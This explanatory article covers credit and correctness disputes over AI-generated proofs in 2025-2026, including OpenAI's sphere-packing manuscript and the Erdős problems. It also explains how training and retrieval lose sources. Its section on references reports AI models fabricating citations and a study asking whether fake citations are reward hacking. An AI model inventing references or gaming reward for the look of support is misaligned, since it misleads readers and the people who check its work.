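# Who is responsible for missing sources and unchecked reasoning in AI-generated mathematics

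## How do mathematicians give credit and take responsibility, and where does AI come in?

AI-generated mathematics is mathematics in which an AI system supplies all or most of the proof. Nearly all of these systems are large language models, text-producing programs that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build for general use. During 2026 these models proved a series of well-known conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathematicians have made two complaints, both based on what they expect of one another. Some papers and announcements used other people's ideas without naming those people, and companies made many arguments public before anyone outside had checked them.

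### Proofs and the ideas in them

A proof is a chain of steps from accepted starting points to a statement, where each step follows from earlier ones by logic alone. A statement that has been proved is called a theorem. The proof that two even numbers add up to an even number takes one line: the numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, so their sum is 2(a + b), which is even. Research proofs work the same way but are much longer, and they rely on earlier theorems whose proofs the author does not repeat.

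According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), a statement of principles endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, mathematicians want a proof to provide both certainty that its conclusion is true and understanding of why it is true. Authors cite theorems for the sake of certainty, because a reader checking a step that uses someone else's result has to know where to find its proof. Authors also cite ideas, even though a reader can check an argument line by line without knowing who first thought of arguing that way, because the way of arguing is often the hard part and the part that others can reuse.

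One example involves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A Millennium Prize Problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, in Quanta Magazine, describes how Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa built such breakdowns by stacking infinitely many layers, each of them a well-behaved solution. But their stack needed an outside force that was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. OpenAI's system removed that obstacle in September 2026. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a strategy but no theorem that settled the prize problem, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem's official description, called them the heroes of the story.

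Attribution means naming the people and works behind an idea, method or result. Uncited borrowing means using an idea without naming its source, whether or not the omission is deliberate. In *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Scientific American quoted critics who complained about uncited borrowing of ideas and arguments in the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026.

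### Priority and careers

Mathematicians give credit to whoever reached a result first, a principle they call priority. Priority matters because a theorem earns its author almost nothing directly, but it builds a reputation that hiring committees, funders and prize juries act on. Alper and colleagues treat attribution to specific authors as the basis of the field's merit-based standards, and they expect students and early-career mathematicians to suffer most if it weakens. Martínez-Zoroa finished a doctorate in 2021. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who worked on the same family of problems with the help of AI, has said that this body of work deserves a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. That case is much harder to make if later papers omit the work.

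Some of the etiquette around credit has survived the arrival of AI. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes searching with collaborators for a particular mathematical object for over two years. A colleague, Aluna Rizzoli, found it with an OpenAI model and 43 hours on a computing cluster. Rizzoli could have published alone, but invited the others to write a joint paper. There was some of the same courtesy even in the quarrel over fluids. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced results on related equations twelve hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI recognised their priority on one of them in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

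An author who claims priority must also look for earlier work. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333 on a website that collects problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Barreto believed this was the first time a language model had settled one of them on its own before any human had. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the problem himself, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

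### Preprints, peer review and the people who sign

Mathematicians usually post a paper themselves, as a preprint, before publishing it in a journal. Almost every modern paper is free to read on the preprint server arXiv, as Scientific American noted in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. A preprint carries a date, which helps show who had a result first, but nobody has vouched for its contents. In peer review, the journal's editor asks one or more specialists to referee the paper. Referees look for errors, judge whether the result is important, and often point out missing references. Peer review can take months or years, and a referee does not promise to have verified every line.

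This arrangement works only while specialists can read papers as fast as they arrive. Scientific American reported that journal editors now receive more AI proofs than they can vet. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős website, told Quanta Magazine that people have had a model write a proof, check it and draft the text, producing papers of 100 to 200 pages. He said no human has read these papers or will read them.

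Neither a preprint server nor a referee guarantees a proof, so the people who sign the paper take both the credit for it and the blame for any errors. Alper and colleagues apply this to AI, saying that authors who use automated tools remain solely responsible for the correctness of the argument and for the completeness and accuracy of its citations.

OpenAI departed from the custom by listing "OpenAI" as the only author of its unit-distance paper of May 2026, which disproved a conjecture of Erdős about points in the plane. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. In its August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI argued that putting human names on a proof generated entirely by a machine would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human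 work. It said its staff would take responsibility for correctness. That is a reasonable position on authorship, but in the same passage the company did not say who is responsible for a missing citation.

### How a language model produces a proof

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, a company has it predict the next word fragment in the training data, which includes published mathematics, and adjusts the weights slightly after each guess to make better guesses more likely. Only the weights remain after training. A paper may have changed them, but they carry no labels showing which paper caused which change. The link to a source can therefore be lost during training, before anyone uses the model.

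The model then undergoes a second kind of training, reinforcement learning. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, explained it to Scientific American as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour until the good becomes more likely. This method suits mathematics because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language without human help. But if the reward depends only on correctness, omitting citations does not lower it.

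Next, somebody writes a prompt, which can be short. OpenAI reported that a single agent (a model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools) with a single prompt produced almost all of the results it published in October 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Prompts can also contain ideas. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that would lead to a proof and other groups the versions that would lead to a disproof. It later gave them other agents' new solution to an easier fluid problem. Readers need to see the prompts to tell what the humans contributed.

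The model then writes at length before it answers, and this working text is its reasoning trace. Sheryl Hsu, another OpenAI researcher, described letting a model think for hours instead of minutes, as it had before. A false step can enter anywhere in the trace, and the prose around it will look as confident as the rest. The trace may also mention a paper or a name that never reaches the final manuscript, so it would be valuable evidence of where an idea came from. OpenAI has published only reduced versions. It released what it described as an abridged chain of thought with the unit-distance proof (OpenAI, 2026) and ten summaries with the October results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) objected to the company calling these summaries "reasoning traces". OpenAI did call them summaries in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

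A model may look up documents while it works, which is called retrieval. The Navier–Stokes agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code. The software can log every document the model opens, and a company that keeps the log can publish it. This makes it easier to credit sources the model retrieved than sources behind ideas that came from its weights, which leave no log.

Large teams of agents make the record harder to follow. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its solution after 88 hours. In solving it, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models write. One person reading at an ordinary speed would need around 800 years to read them all. OpenAI used another of its tools, Codex, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the rest.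 Each time ideas are condensed like this, the names of the people they came from may be lost.

Someone, or some model, has to turn the result into a paper. In August OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts with the same model that had found the arguments. Whoever writes the paper has to work out afterwards which earlier works the argument draws on, and a model that drafts the bibliography may add a fabricated reference, one to a work that does not exist or does not support the claim. DePue's *Cited by AGI* counts 16,576 references to 9,399 human authors across the October manuscripts, but this count does not show whether the cited works supplied the ideas.

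Checking comes last and varies widely. Liam Price, who works with Barreto on the Erdős problems, gives each solution to a fresh chatbot to check and repeats this until a solution passes. Price does not know enough mathematics to verify the result, so the pair look for experts who will. For the unit-distance proof, outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Other results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, though people still have to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean matches the theorem in the paper.

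### Where the ideas came from, and whether the reasoning is right

These are two questions, and an answer to one of them does not answer the other.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as eWeek reported in *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. On Bloom's website "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, blamed the model for passing off other people's answers as its own. Bloom's account instead suggests that the fault lay with a person, who announced the model's useful literature search as a discovery. This error in credit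 could be seen without finding a mistake in the mathematics.

In February 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's model got the mathematics wrong in its attempt at the second of ten research problems in a set called First Proof. OpenAI at first thought the attempt was probably correct, but concluded that it was wrong after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outsiders. The error was one that even a complete list of sources would not have fixed.

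The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows most clearly that checking whether a proof is correct is separate from identifying its sources. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge released the proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no paper. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Identifying its sources took longer. On 22 November, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) added a census of the published results used in the Lean code to a 265-page draft guide, which was still unfinished. Even a full census of these results would not show where the model got the idea of combining them.

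### Timeline

- **October 2025:** Weil announces that GPT-5 has solved ten open Erdős problems, and Bloom replies that it found existing solutions.
- **20 May 2026:** OpenAI publishes a model's disproof of Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, on how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart.
- **2 June 2026:** Alper and colleagues publish the Leiden Declaration.
- **1 August 2026:** OpenAI announces ten results by its Astra model (the August release).
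- **8 September 2026:** OpenAI publishes its system's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, with a Lean proof.
- **6 October 2026:** OpenAI publishes 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (the October release).
- **20 November 2026:** Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community certifies it the next day.

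## Which earlier ideas did AI-written proofs use without credit?

The documented cases differ in how much of the earlier work reappeared and where credit was missing. In the clearest cases, people announced already published theorems as new. In a dispute over sphere packing, the theorem was new, but OpenAI did not name the mathematicians who had already applied one of the proof's main tools to the same problem. In a dispute over group theory, OpenAI credited the earlier papers in its manuscript but not in its announcement.

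### Existing solutions announced as new

GPT-5 had only found published solutions to the ten Erdős problems that Kevin Weil credited it with solving in October 2025. This kind of error is the most serious, because the earlier mathematicians could have lost credit for a whole result. It was also the easiest to avoid, because the papers showed who had written them and when.

A better literature search would have prevented Kevin Barreto's mistake over Problem 333, whereas Weil's mistake came after a successful search. The model did write a proof for Barreto, and its argument may have differed from the one Erdős had published, but the theorem was already 48 years old.

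One earlier document with the same statement settles a dispute of this kind. The people most likely to know of such a document also use Bloom's website, which helps explain why Barreto's correction took only hours. An uncredited method is harder to spot, because the earlier paper proves a different theorem and often only a specialist will recognise the step.

### What OpenAI released in August

The disputes over sphere packing and group theory come from the August release, which contained results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal version of Astra, which OpenAI described as its next major model, found all of the results.

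| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space |
| Binary and spherical codes | Exponentially smaller limits on how many code words can stay a given distance apart |
| Non-sofic groups | The first example of a group that finite permutations cannot approximate |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | A disproof: infinitely many different groups share one von Neumann algebra |
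| Arithmetic circuits | New minimum sizes for circuits and formulas that compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant |
| Quantum parallel repetition | The chance of winning many copies of a two-player quantum game at once falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Even a rough answer, within a factor of n^(1/400), is hard to compute |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of a convex body whose centroid is its only interior grid point |
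| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | Faster than exponential growth as the number of colours rises |
| Extremal graph theory | Disproofs of two conjectures about networks that avoid a given pattern |

OpenAI said the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charges for its model Sol. The programmer Willison (2026) read this as a price per problem, but OpenAI gave it as a total. Willison also noted that the company had not disclosed its prompts or how many problems it had tried without success. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quoted the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems and not solved them.

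Once the manuscripts were ready, the model wrote a Lean version of each argument. The manuscripts run to 249 pages, and the Lean code contains no unproven steps, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). OpenAI also published *How the Ideas Came Together*, which an AI model wrote after reading the original reasoning traces and the finished papers. Each chapter reconstructs how a proof took shape. Readers have only this reconstruction to check whether a particular paper came up while the model was working.

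Some AI-written proofs may have no list of consulted documents to publish. After the announcement, Levent Alpöge gave the ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable solved five of them within 24 hours, as thezvi reported, and on Ehrhart's conjecture it reached essentially the same argument as Astra. Because Fable could not look anything up, whatever it used from the literature came from its weights.

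### The Cohn–Elkies bound

The sphere-packing problem asks what fraction of space equal balls can fill without overlapping. That fraction is the density of the packing. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published a method for proving upper limits on it in 2003, and Dmitry Gorbachev developed the same approach independently. The method uses a function f on n-dimensional space together with its Fourier transform f̂, which records how strongly waves of each frequency contribute to f. Cohn and Miller (2016), in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing*, state the theorem with three conditions on a suitably well-behaved f and a distance r:

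- f and f̂ have the same nonzero value at the origin.
- f is zero or negative at every point whose distance from the origin is r or more.
- f̂ is zero or positive everywhere.

If such an f exists, no packing has a density greater than the volume of a ball of radius r/2.

The proof is short when the centres of the balls form a lattice, a grid that repeats in every direction. Scale the lattice so that the closest centres lie exactly r apart, and let V be the volume of space per centre. The Poisson summation formula, a classical identity, equates the sum of f over the lattice points with 1/V times the sum of f̂ over a related lattice. Every lattice point except the origin lies at distance r or more, where f is not positive, so the first sum is at most f(0). No term of the second sum is negative, so the second sum divided by V is at least f̂(0)/V. Therefore f(0) ≥ f̂(0)/V, and since f(0) = f̂(0),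 V must be at least 1. The packing therefore has at most one ball, of radius r/2, per unit of volume. A longer version of the argument covers packings that are not lattices.

A smaller r gives a stronger bound, but finding an f with a small r is hard. In dimension 8, Maryna Viazovska found a function whose bound exactly matches the best known packing, which proved that packing optimal. A team of five, including Viazovska, Cohn and Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, did the same in dimension 24.

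Astra proved how far the method can go in high dimensions, which nobody had done before. According to OpenAI's manuscript, the best bound the method can give in d dimensions shrinks like 2^(−0.6044d), while the previous record, from 1978, shrinks like 2^(−0.5991d). In 1,000 dimensions, the new bound is about 40 times lower than the 1978 one, ignoring slower-growing factors.

### What the Mellin transform does

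Both halves of the proof rely on the Mellin transform. For a function f that depends only on the distance r from the origin, it is

M[f](s) = ∫₀^∞ f(r) r^(s−1) dr

Each value of s, which may be a complex number, gives one weighted total of f. The advantage lies in how this combines with the Fourier transform. For a function of distance alone, the Fourier formula uses a kernel that depends only on the product of distance and frequency, and the Mellin transform turns a formula like that into simple multiplication. In n dimensions the result is

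M[f̂](s) = π^(n/2 − s) · Γ(s/2) / Γ((n − s)/2) · M[f](n − s)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. Taking a Fourier transform amounts to replacing s with n − s and multiplying by a known factor. The bell curve f(r) = e^(−πr²) provides a check. It equals its own Fourier transform, and its Mellin transform is ½π^(−s/2)Γ(s/2). Substituting this into both sides of the formula gives matching powers of π and matching gamma functions.

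This equation appears in Section 5 of the 2016 paper. Cohn and Miller were looking for formulas for the best functions in dimensions 8 and 24. Their computations suggested that in dimension 8, with both functions equal to 1 at the origin, f begins 1 − (27/10)r² and f̂ begins 1 − (3/2)r². They could not explain why these coefficients should be such simple fractions. They could also state the problem in terms of the Mellin transform, because each coefficient of f corresponds to a particular value of the Mellin transform of f̂.

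Astra's proof uses the same equation for a different purpose. It converts any candidate f into a function g whose Fourier transform is −g and that is nonnegative outside a ball of radius R. A smaller R means a stronger packing bound. The positive and negative parts of g cancel, so the negative part makes up half of g's total size, and it lies entirely inside the ball. The Mellin equation, together with estimates for complex values of s, shows that a ball with a radius below about √d/π can contain only an exponentially small share of such a function, so R cannot be much smaller than that. The second half of the proof starts from the Mellin transform of the bell curve and builds functions whose R is arbitrarily close to this radius.

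An earlier attempt without this step had stalled. According to the reconstruction OpenAI published, standard inequalities showed only that R must be at least about 0.28√d, short of the true value of about 0.32√d.

### What OpenAI's manuscript left out

In the manuscript, OpenAI describes the calculation behind the equation as standard and cites a 1971 textbook by Elias Stein and Guido Weiss and an online handbook of mathematical functions. The chapter's bibliography lists two papers that Miller co-wrote, but not the 2016 paper with Cohn. In *How the Ideas Came Together*, the equation appears near the top of the second page, with the same two references.

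OpenAI's proof depends on the Mellin equation, as Scientific American reported, but the magazine went too far in saying that the argument first appeared in the 2016 paper and that OpenAI's paper presented it as its own. OpenAI did not claim the equation as a discovery, and Cohn and Miller had referred readers to a textbook for it. Their narrower claim rests on having applied the Mellin transform to functions of the Cohn–Elkies type ten years before OpenAI did, which the manuscript does not mention.

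In a note dated 3 August, *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) objected that applying the Mellin transform to Cohn–Elkies functions was presented as if it were the proof's first new idea. Miller was otherwise deeply impressed by the result, and thought the reconstruction was scientifically crucial because it explains the key steps behind the discovery.

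Miller also wanted the work of Cohn and various collaborators to be more prominent, so that readers could tell which ideas were new. The documents support this criticism. OpenAI states in the manuscript that Cohn and four others conjectured the exact rate in a 2020 paper. The sphere-packing chapter of *How the Ideas Came Together* cites that paper once, alongside two others, but does not mention the conjecture, so someone reading only this reconstruction would not learn that a specific answer had already been proposed.

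It is harder to tell whether the model got the step from Cohn and Miller. Miller was sure that OpenAI had trained on the 2016 paper, and asked what else could explain the similarity between the passages. The formula is weak evidence, because any correct statement of a textbook identity will look much the same. The decision to use it on this problem is better evidence, although a specialist could have made the same choice independently after noticing that the Fourier formula depends only on a product. But the duty to cite applies even to an author who reached the same idea alone.

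The 2016 paper would also have been easy to find. When Miller typed "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" into Google, it was the first result. An hour later, OpenAI's posting ranked above it. The query needs no inside knowledge, since it combines the names of the problem's main method and the tool.

Miller suggested that OpenAI may have been careless about citations, or that the model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that the company can no longer find the right sources. Miller hoped for the second explanation. It could explain why a first draft lacked the reference, but the Google result shows that a person could have found the paper by ordinary means. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscript, so even if the model could not identify its source, somebody failed to search for earlier uses of the method.

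Miller was harsher in comments to Scientific American, saying that OpenAI was ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that the pattern looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct. There was little evidence of a pattern at that stage. In the note, Miller had described reading little further than the second page and expecting the same problem to recur elsewhere. One missing reference in an important step justifies a correction, and perhaps an audit of the other chapters, but it does not show that anyone omitted the paper on purpose.

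### Credit in the paper but not in the announcement

The result on non-sofic groups drew similar criticism, although the manuscript handled its sources better. A group is a collection of operations that can follow one another and can all be undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Its multiplication table records the result of following any operation with another. A group is sofic if reshufflings of a finite set of objects can imitate every finite piece of this table as accurately as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of one that was not.

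Astra's proof relies on two earlier theorems. The Rényi Institute (2026), a Hungarian mathematics institute, described both in an article about the work of its senior researcher Gábor Kun. In 2016, Kun proved that if a group has property (T), a strong form of rigidity, the finite networks approximating it break up, after negligible changes, into expanders, which are networks without bottlenecks. In 2019, Kun and Andreas Thom showed that if a good approximation sits on a single expander, any group whose operations commute with those of the property (T) group must also have good finite approximations, in a strong sense.

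Together, the theorems suggest pairing a property (T) group with a commuting group that is known to lack those finite approximations. If the combined group were sofic, the 2019 theorem would produce a contradiction. But Kun's theorem gives many separate expanders, and the theorem by Kun and Thom requires just one. OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together* describes this mismatch and credits both theorems by name. The model contributed a group whose structure repeats inside itself, which made it possible to match the separate expanders and extract a single usable one. Thompson's group V, which is infinite, then supplies the contradiction.

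The Rényi Institute confirmed that the manuscript names the two theorems as the principal inputs to this part of the proof. Since Kun works there, the institute had every reason to object if the credit had been missing. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, also told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper. The magazine nevertheless grouped this result with sphere packing as one that used recent ideas without properly citing them. That is a fair criticism of the announcement but not of the manuscript. (Thom has raised a separate question, whether private ChatGPT sessions fed into the proof, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*.)

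OpenAI's original announcement said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", a phrase Willison quoted the same day. The claim is literally defensible even for soficity, because nobody had found a non-sofic group or proved that none exists. Fournier-Facio objected that the papers of 2016 and 2019 show the field was still making progress. Someone who read only the announcement would have thought humans were stuck on the problem, when two of them had recently proved the theorems that the solution needed. Fournier-Facio blamed a "big PR machine" for this, not the people who wrote the paper.

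The phrase gives a similar impression of sphere packing. There had been no progress on the main result, the record exponent, since 1978. But in the manuscript OpenAI cites a 2014 theorem by Cohn and Yufei Zhao, which shows that the Cohn–Elkies method always does at least as well as the 1978 bound. It also cites the 2020 conjecture that predicted the exact answer. The day after the release, SiliconANGLE wrote only that the problems had been open for at least a decade, which implies nothing about the work done on them in that time.

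A misleading announcement can matter as much as a missing footnote. Far more people read a company's web page than a 249-page manuscript, including journalists, funders and members of hiring committees who could not judge the manuscript themselves. The manuscript names Kun and Thom, but the announcement did not mention their work.

A citation also helps less when the paper does not make clear what the cited work contributed. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked for years on quantum parallel repetition, the study of how quickly two players' chance of winning every copy of a game falls as they play more copies at once. The players share entangled particles but cannot talk to each other. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance falls at a polynomial rate, and Astra's proof improves this to an exponential one. According to thezvi, Yuen was gratified that the proof starts where his 2016 paper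 left off. The bibliography of *How the Ideas Came Together* lists that paper.

However, Yuen complained in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the write-up covers routine preparation at length, then presents the decisive step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. Yuen thought the techniques in that step were probably familiar to specialists in neighbouring fields, and asked anyone who recognised the calculations to say so. Until somebody does, even an expert on the problem cannot tell whether the step is new or should be credited to an earlier author.

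### OpenAI's response

OpenAI later changed the "no progress" wording to something more accurate, according to Scientific American. A spokesperson repeated to the magazine that the company took responsibility for correctness, and said it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. OpenAI planned "small updates" to the paper that week, in line with normal academic practice.

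The complaints were about credit, but the statement did not mention the 2016 paper or specify what the updates would change. Mathematicians often revise preprints, and adding a reference after a colleague writes in is routine. Miller had tried to reach the company directly but found no contact address for the work, and reported on 16 August that OpenAI had still not responded. It remains unclear whether the company has added the missing reference.

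## Why do language models lose or invent their sources, and how often does it happen?

Miller's more charitable explanation for the missing sphere-packing reference is that the model had absorbed its sources too thoroughly for anyone to trace them. This is close to how training works. After training, a model can reproduce an argument without any traceable record of where it came from. It can also cite a paper that does not exist, because it generates references in the same way as any other text.

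### How training discards the source

The small adjustments that training makes to the weights follow a formula. For each batch of passages, the software computes the loss, a measure that is high when the model gave a low probability to the word fragments that actually came next. It then changes the weights to reduce the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss on the batch. The gradient ∇L contains one number per weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. The step size η is small, so a single batch changes the weights only slightly.

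A training batch mixes passages from unrelated documents, and the software combines their gradients before it changes any weight. The next batch changes the same weights again. By the end of training, each weight equals its starting value plus the sum of very many small changes, and nobody can work out the separate changes from the total.

Titles and author names are part of the training text too, so a model learns some links between ideas and people. These links should be strongest where many documents mention the two together. Textbooks use Poisson's name when they present Poisson summation, but the step of applying the Mellin transform to Cohn–Elkies functions has no name, so a model can learn to take it without learning whom to cite. A model can also learn an idea from lecture notes or later papers that do not name the original source.

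### How a model writes a reference

A model writes a reference one fragment at a time. After an author's name, it assigns probabilities to possible continuations, such as a co-author or a year, and the software picks one. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the finished reference exists. The result is usually correct for a famous paper, because the right continuation has appeared many times in the training data. For an obscure paper, the software is more likely to pick a plausible fragment from a similar paper instead. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Only 40–50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field.

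*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes a false citation by Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia's solution to Erdős Problem 652 relied on "Theorem 2.1" of a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir, but the research team could find no such theorem. A 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians contains a similar theorem, with the exponents 3/5 and 4/5 where Aletheia had written 2/3 and 2/3. The argument worked once the team put in the correct exponents.

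Later training may make fabrication worse. In preference tuning, a company trains a model to give the answers that raters prefer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that this rewards answers for looking well supported, whether or not the references are real. If so, training would encourage fabrication, and building larger models would not remove it. To test this, the study compares versions of the same model saved after different stages of training. The tests include questions about real but rarely cited papers, for which inventing a reference is easier than recalling the real one.

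### What retrieval changes

With retrieval, the software gives the model a document's text, often with its title and authors, so the model can copy the reference. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested this by showing models 30 records and asking them to cite about ten. The worst model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote citations matching none of the records 1.12% of the time. The rate was 0.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

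Ordinary web search gives less control, because the model decides when to search and can still add references from its weights. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 92.7% of the links ChatGPT cited with gpt-4o came from its search results, compared with 98.5% with gpt-5. A link from outside the results may still be genuine, but nobody can confirm it from the search log. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that commercial systems with web access still fabricate references.

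A real reference can also fail to support the claim it accompanies. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the blogger aarontay, separates this problem from references to works that do not exist. Retrieval helps less with unsupported claims than with nonexistent works, and it helps least with uncited borrowing. A model might open ten papers and cite all ten correctly, while the decisive step comes from its weights and has no citation.

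### Why a search afterwards can miss the source

Somebody can also search the literature after the proof is finished, and language models are good at this. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using GPT-5 to update Bloom's list of Erdős problems. The model found published full solutions to some problems and, for ten others, published partial progress that the list had not recorded.

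But a search can miss a source that states the same mathematics in different words. In Problem 1089, Erdős asked for the smallest number g such that any g points in d-dimensional space have at least n different distances between them. Bannai and Bannai answered this in a remark in a 1981 paper about "s-distance sets", which are sets of points with at most s different distances between them. The two questions are equivalent because the largest set with at most n − 1 distances has g − 1 points. Bannai and Bannai seem not to have known that they had answered Erdős's question, so a search for the problem by name would not have found their paper.

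Other sources turned up in even less likely places. Feng and colleagues report that the answer to Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question from the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Even these were whole solutions, which are easier to spot than a borrowed method.

### Tracing an output back to training documents

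Training-data attribution tries to trace an output to its sources by estimating how much each training document influenced it. The most direct test is to train the model again without one document and see whether the output changes. But methods that rely on repeated retraining require too much computation even for moderately sized models, according to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025).

Influence functions avoid retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to machine learning in 2017. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the calculation as a dot product of two gradients with an adjustment between them. In symbols, the influence of a training document z on an output y is

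I(z, y) = −∇L(y)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the document pushes on the weights. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying by its inverse converts the push into an estimate of how far the weights would move. The dot product with ∇L(y) then gives how that movement would affect the output. A negative result means giving the document more weight in training would have made the output more likely.

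For example, suppose training fits a single weight to 100 numbers by minimising half the squared error, so the weight settles at their average, 50. One of the numbers is 149, so its gradient is 50 − 149 = −99, and H is 1. Because each number counts for one hundredth of the total, the formula predicts that removing 149 lowers the average by 99/100, to 49.01. The true average of the other 99 numbers is 49.

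Influence functions are much harder to use on language models because H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 100 billion weights, H would have 10²² entries. Researchers use approximations, but they also need a gradient for every document they want to compare. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* notes that several studies have found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* describes a newer method, which trains one copy of the model slightly towards the output and another slightly away from it, then ranks documents by how much their loss differs between the two copies. This still requires running both copies on every document.

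Outsiders cannot do any of this with the models behind the disputed proofs, because they would need the weights to compute gradients and the training documents to compare, and the companies publish neither. Software is less of an obstacle, since the library *dattri-LLM* (2026) can run attribution at the scale of large language models. A company could run the analysis itself, but others would have reason to ask how it chose the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try different methods until one supported a desired claim.

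Even an exact score for how much each training document influenced the model would not show who deserves credit for having an idea first. If 40 documents contain the same argument, removing any one of them changes the model very little, so the paper that introduced the argument might score close to zero, and a later textbook could easily score higher.

### Gemini and the Erdős problems

The best evidence on how often a model's solution to an open mathematical problem turns out to exist already comes from Feng and colleagues. From 2 to 9 December 2025 they ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's website. Aletheia includes a checker that reads its proofs in ordinary language, and it returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these definitely, and 137 were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those solved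 a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended. That left 13:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Seemingly new solution to the whole problem | 2 |
| Seemingly new solution to part of the problem | 3 |
| Own solution, but people later found one in the literature | 3 |
| Model found that the literature already contained a solution | 5 |

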